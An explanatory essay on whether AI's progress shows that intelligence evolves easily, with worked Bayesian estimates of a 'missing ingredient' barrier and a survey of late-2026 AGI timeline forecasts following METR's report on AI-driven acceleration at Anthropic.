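Current systems fall short of human-level AI. But they can do far more than any system that existed when Shulman and Bostrom wrote in 2012, and developers built them without anything like a rerun of evolution.

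### Does the success of AI show that intelligence evolves easily?

The success of AI is good evidence that engineers can avoid most of evolution's search. If human-level AI turns out to need 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, that will be twelve orders of magnitude less than the evolution anchor, a reduction within the range that Shulman and Bostrom thought possible.

In an online discussion of the anchor, one participant argued that it was no longer worth considering. He thought AI had progressed about as fast as one would expect if engineers needed only enough computation to train networks comparable to parts of a brain. Another replied that the anchor was only meant as an upper limit on the computation needed. That is fair, but an upper limit becomes less useful when engineers seem to be getting close to human-level AI with a tiny fraction of that computation.

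It's much harder to infer that evolution itself was easy. Language models first learn by predicting text, most of which people wrote. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described this training as a crude but practical substitute for evolution. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in 10<sup>1000</sup>, engineers on that planet would still have plenty of text by intelligent beings to train models on.

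This text contains the results of a great deal of thinking. Suppose an AI learns from 10 trillion words, each of which took its writer one second. If a brain does 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, the writers' brains did about 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP while producing them, or 20 times as much as the largest published training run of 2025. That doesn't count the writers' earlier learning or the evolution that produced their brains.

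Engineers also borrowed from evolution through artificial neural networks, which began as simplified models of networks of neurons. If nervous systems evolved only through great luck, researchers benefited from that luck by studying brains.

The success of AI is arguably some evidence about evolution, though. In the Hard Intelligence scenario, workable algorithms for intelligence are rare. Most language models use a transformer, a fairly simple design that differs from a brain in many ways. If a design this different can learn to write programs and prove theorems, workable algorithms may be more common than in that scenario.

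AI systems learn by trial and error as well as by imitation. Developers have them attempt problems in mathematics and programming, check the answers automatically, and reinforce whatever worked. In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaZero to play chess better than any person without showing it human games. But chess has exact rules and a clear winner, and language models start trial and error only after learning from human text.

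Someone might reasonably think that today's AI was twice as likely to exist if intelligence evolves easily as if it doesn't. This would raise even odds that intelligence evolves easily to 2 to 1. A second independent origin of an innovation is far stronger evidence, since it can be more than 1,000 times as likely if the innovation evolves easily. Octopuses, whose intelligence evolved separately from ours, are therefore still better evidence than language models about how easily intelligence evolves.

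### Updating on the progress so far

A forecaster doesn't need to know how easily intelligence evolves. She needs to know whether engineers still lack something that evolution found by luck. Suppose she started with a 20 percent chance that they did, and thinks that the progress since then was four times as likely without such a barrier as with one. The probability that there is a barrier is now

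(0.2 × 1) ÷ (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 4) = 0.2/3.4, or about 6 percent.

The factor of four is only an example. If the progress was twice as likely without a barrier as with one, the answer is 11 percent, and if it was twenty times as likely, about 1 percent. She should choose a lower factor if she thinks that AI systems can make a lot of progress by imitating people even when they lack the missing ingredient.

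The calculation also assumes that a barrier would probably have slowed progress by now. But a barrier might stop engineers only at the last stage before human-level AI, for example if the improbable part of evolution came between apes and humans. In that case, the progress so far is equally likely with or without a barrier, so the probability stays at 20 percent.

Most forecasters would probably consider both possibilities. The last column of the table shows how the barrier affects a forecast for 2035. It assumes a 60 percent chance of human-level AI by then if nothing is missing and a 10 percent chance if something is.

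| When the barrier would slow progress | Chance of a barrier after the update | Chance of human-level AI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| By now | 6% | 57% |
| Equally likely by now or only at the last stage | 14% | 53% |
| Only at the last stage | 20% | 50% |

In the middle row, the forecaster starts with a 10 percent chance of each kind of barrier. The chance of an early barrier falls to about 3 percent, while the chance of a late one rises slightly to 11 percent. Most of her remaining worry is therefore about a late barrier, which nobody has been able to test yet.

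Language used to be the most obvious candidate for a late barrier. But AI systems have learned to use language from human text, so engineers didn't need to repeat whatever luck its evolution required. Any remaining barrier would have to be something that systems can't learn from text and developers can't easily train in other ways.

Judgment could be an example, given METR's results. If evolution got lucky in producing whatever lets people choose good research questions, AI might keep getting better at tasks with checkable answers and still fail at choosing those questions. Suppose the forecaster thinks any barrier would be a late one, and that AI's poor judgment today is one and a half times as likely if there is such a barrier as if there isn't. Her probability of a late barrier then rises from 20 to 27 percent, and her forecast for 2035 falls from 50 to 46 percent.

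However, judgment may be improving more slowly simply because it is harder to train, rather than because an ingredient is missing. Developers train systems most effectively when a computer can check the answer, and nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice. If AI systems steadily improve at METR's open-ended tasks over the next few years, a late barrier will look less likely.

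### Forecasts in late 2026

In November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation of Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused this, and it found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress.

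According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI), METR's best guess is that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. METR put the overall speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure from the public version. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

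In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that Anthropic seems to have already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company defines as making two years of progress in one.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its dates soon after METR's report. In August, the group's forecaster with the earliest dates had given a 50 percent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. The group defines this as an AI so good that a company would rather use it alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all predicted that such an AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work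 would arrive before 2028.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He worries that some people now treat 2027 as the expected date for superintelligence instead of a possible one. Naam thinks the company data contradict such early dates.

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, gave later dates. In late July 2026 it forecast the first general AI system for October 2032 and a weaker version for August 2028, but that was before METR's report on Anthropic.

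Lifland and colleagues don't use the evolution of intelligence in any of the methods they list in November. They extrapolate from how good AI is at choosing research directions, how much it speeds up researchers, how much of Anthropic's research it has automated, and how these figures have changed. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had also used time horizons and AI companies' revenue (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Like Cotra, they still estimate how much effective compute a milestone needs, but from measurements of AI instead of nematodes and brains.

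Metaculus combines many people's judgments, so we can't tell from its dates whether anyone took evolution into account. The argument matters most to people who expect AGI to be far off. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* notes that those who still expect this mostly think current methods will eventually fail. If they do, measurements of today's systems will be little help in predicting how long their replacements will take, and forecasters will again have to ask whether evolution needed luck to produce intelligence.
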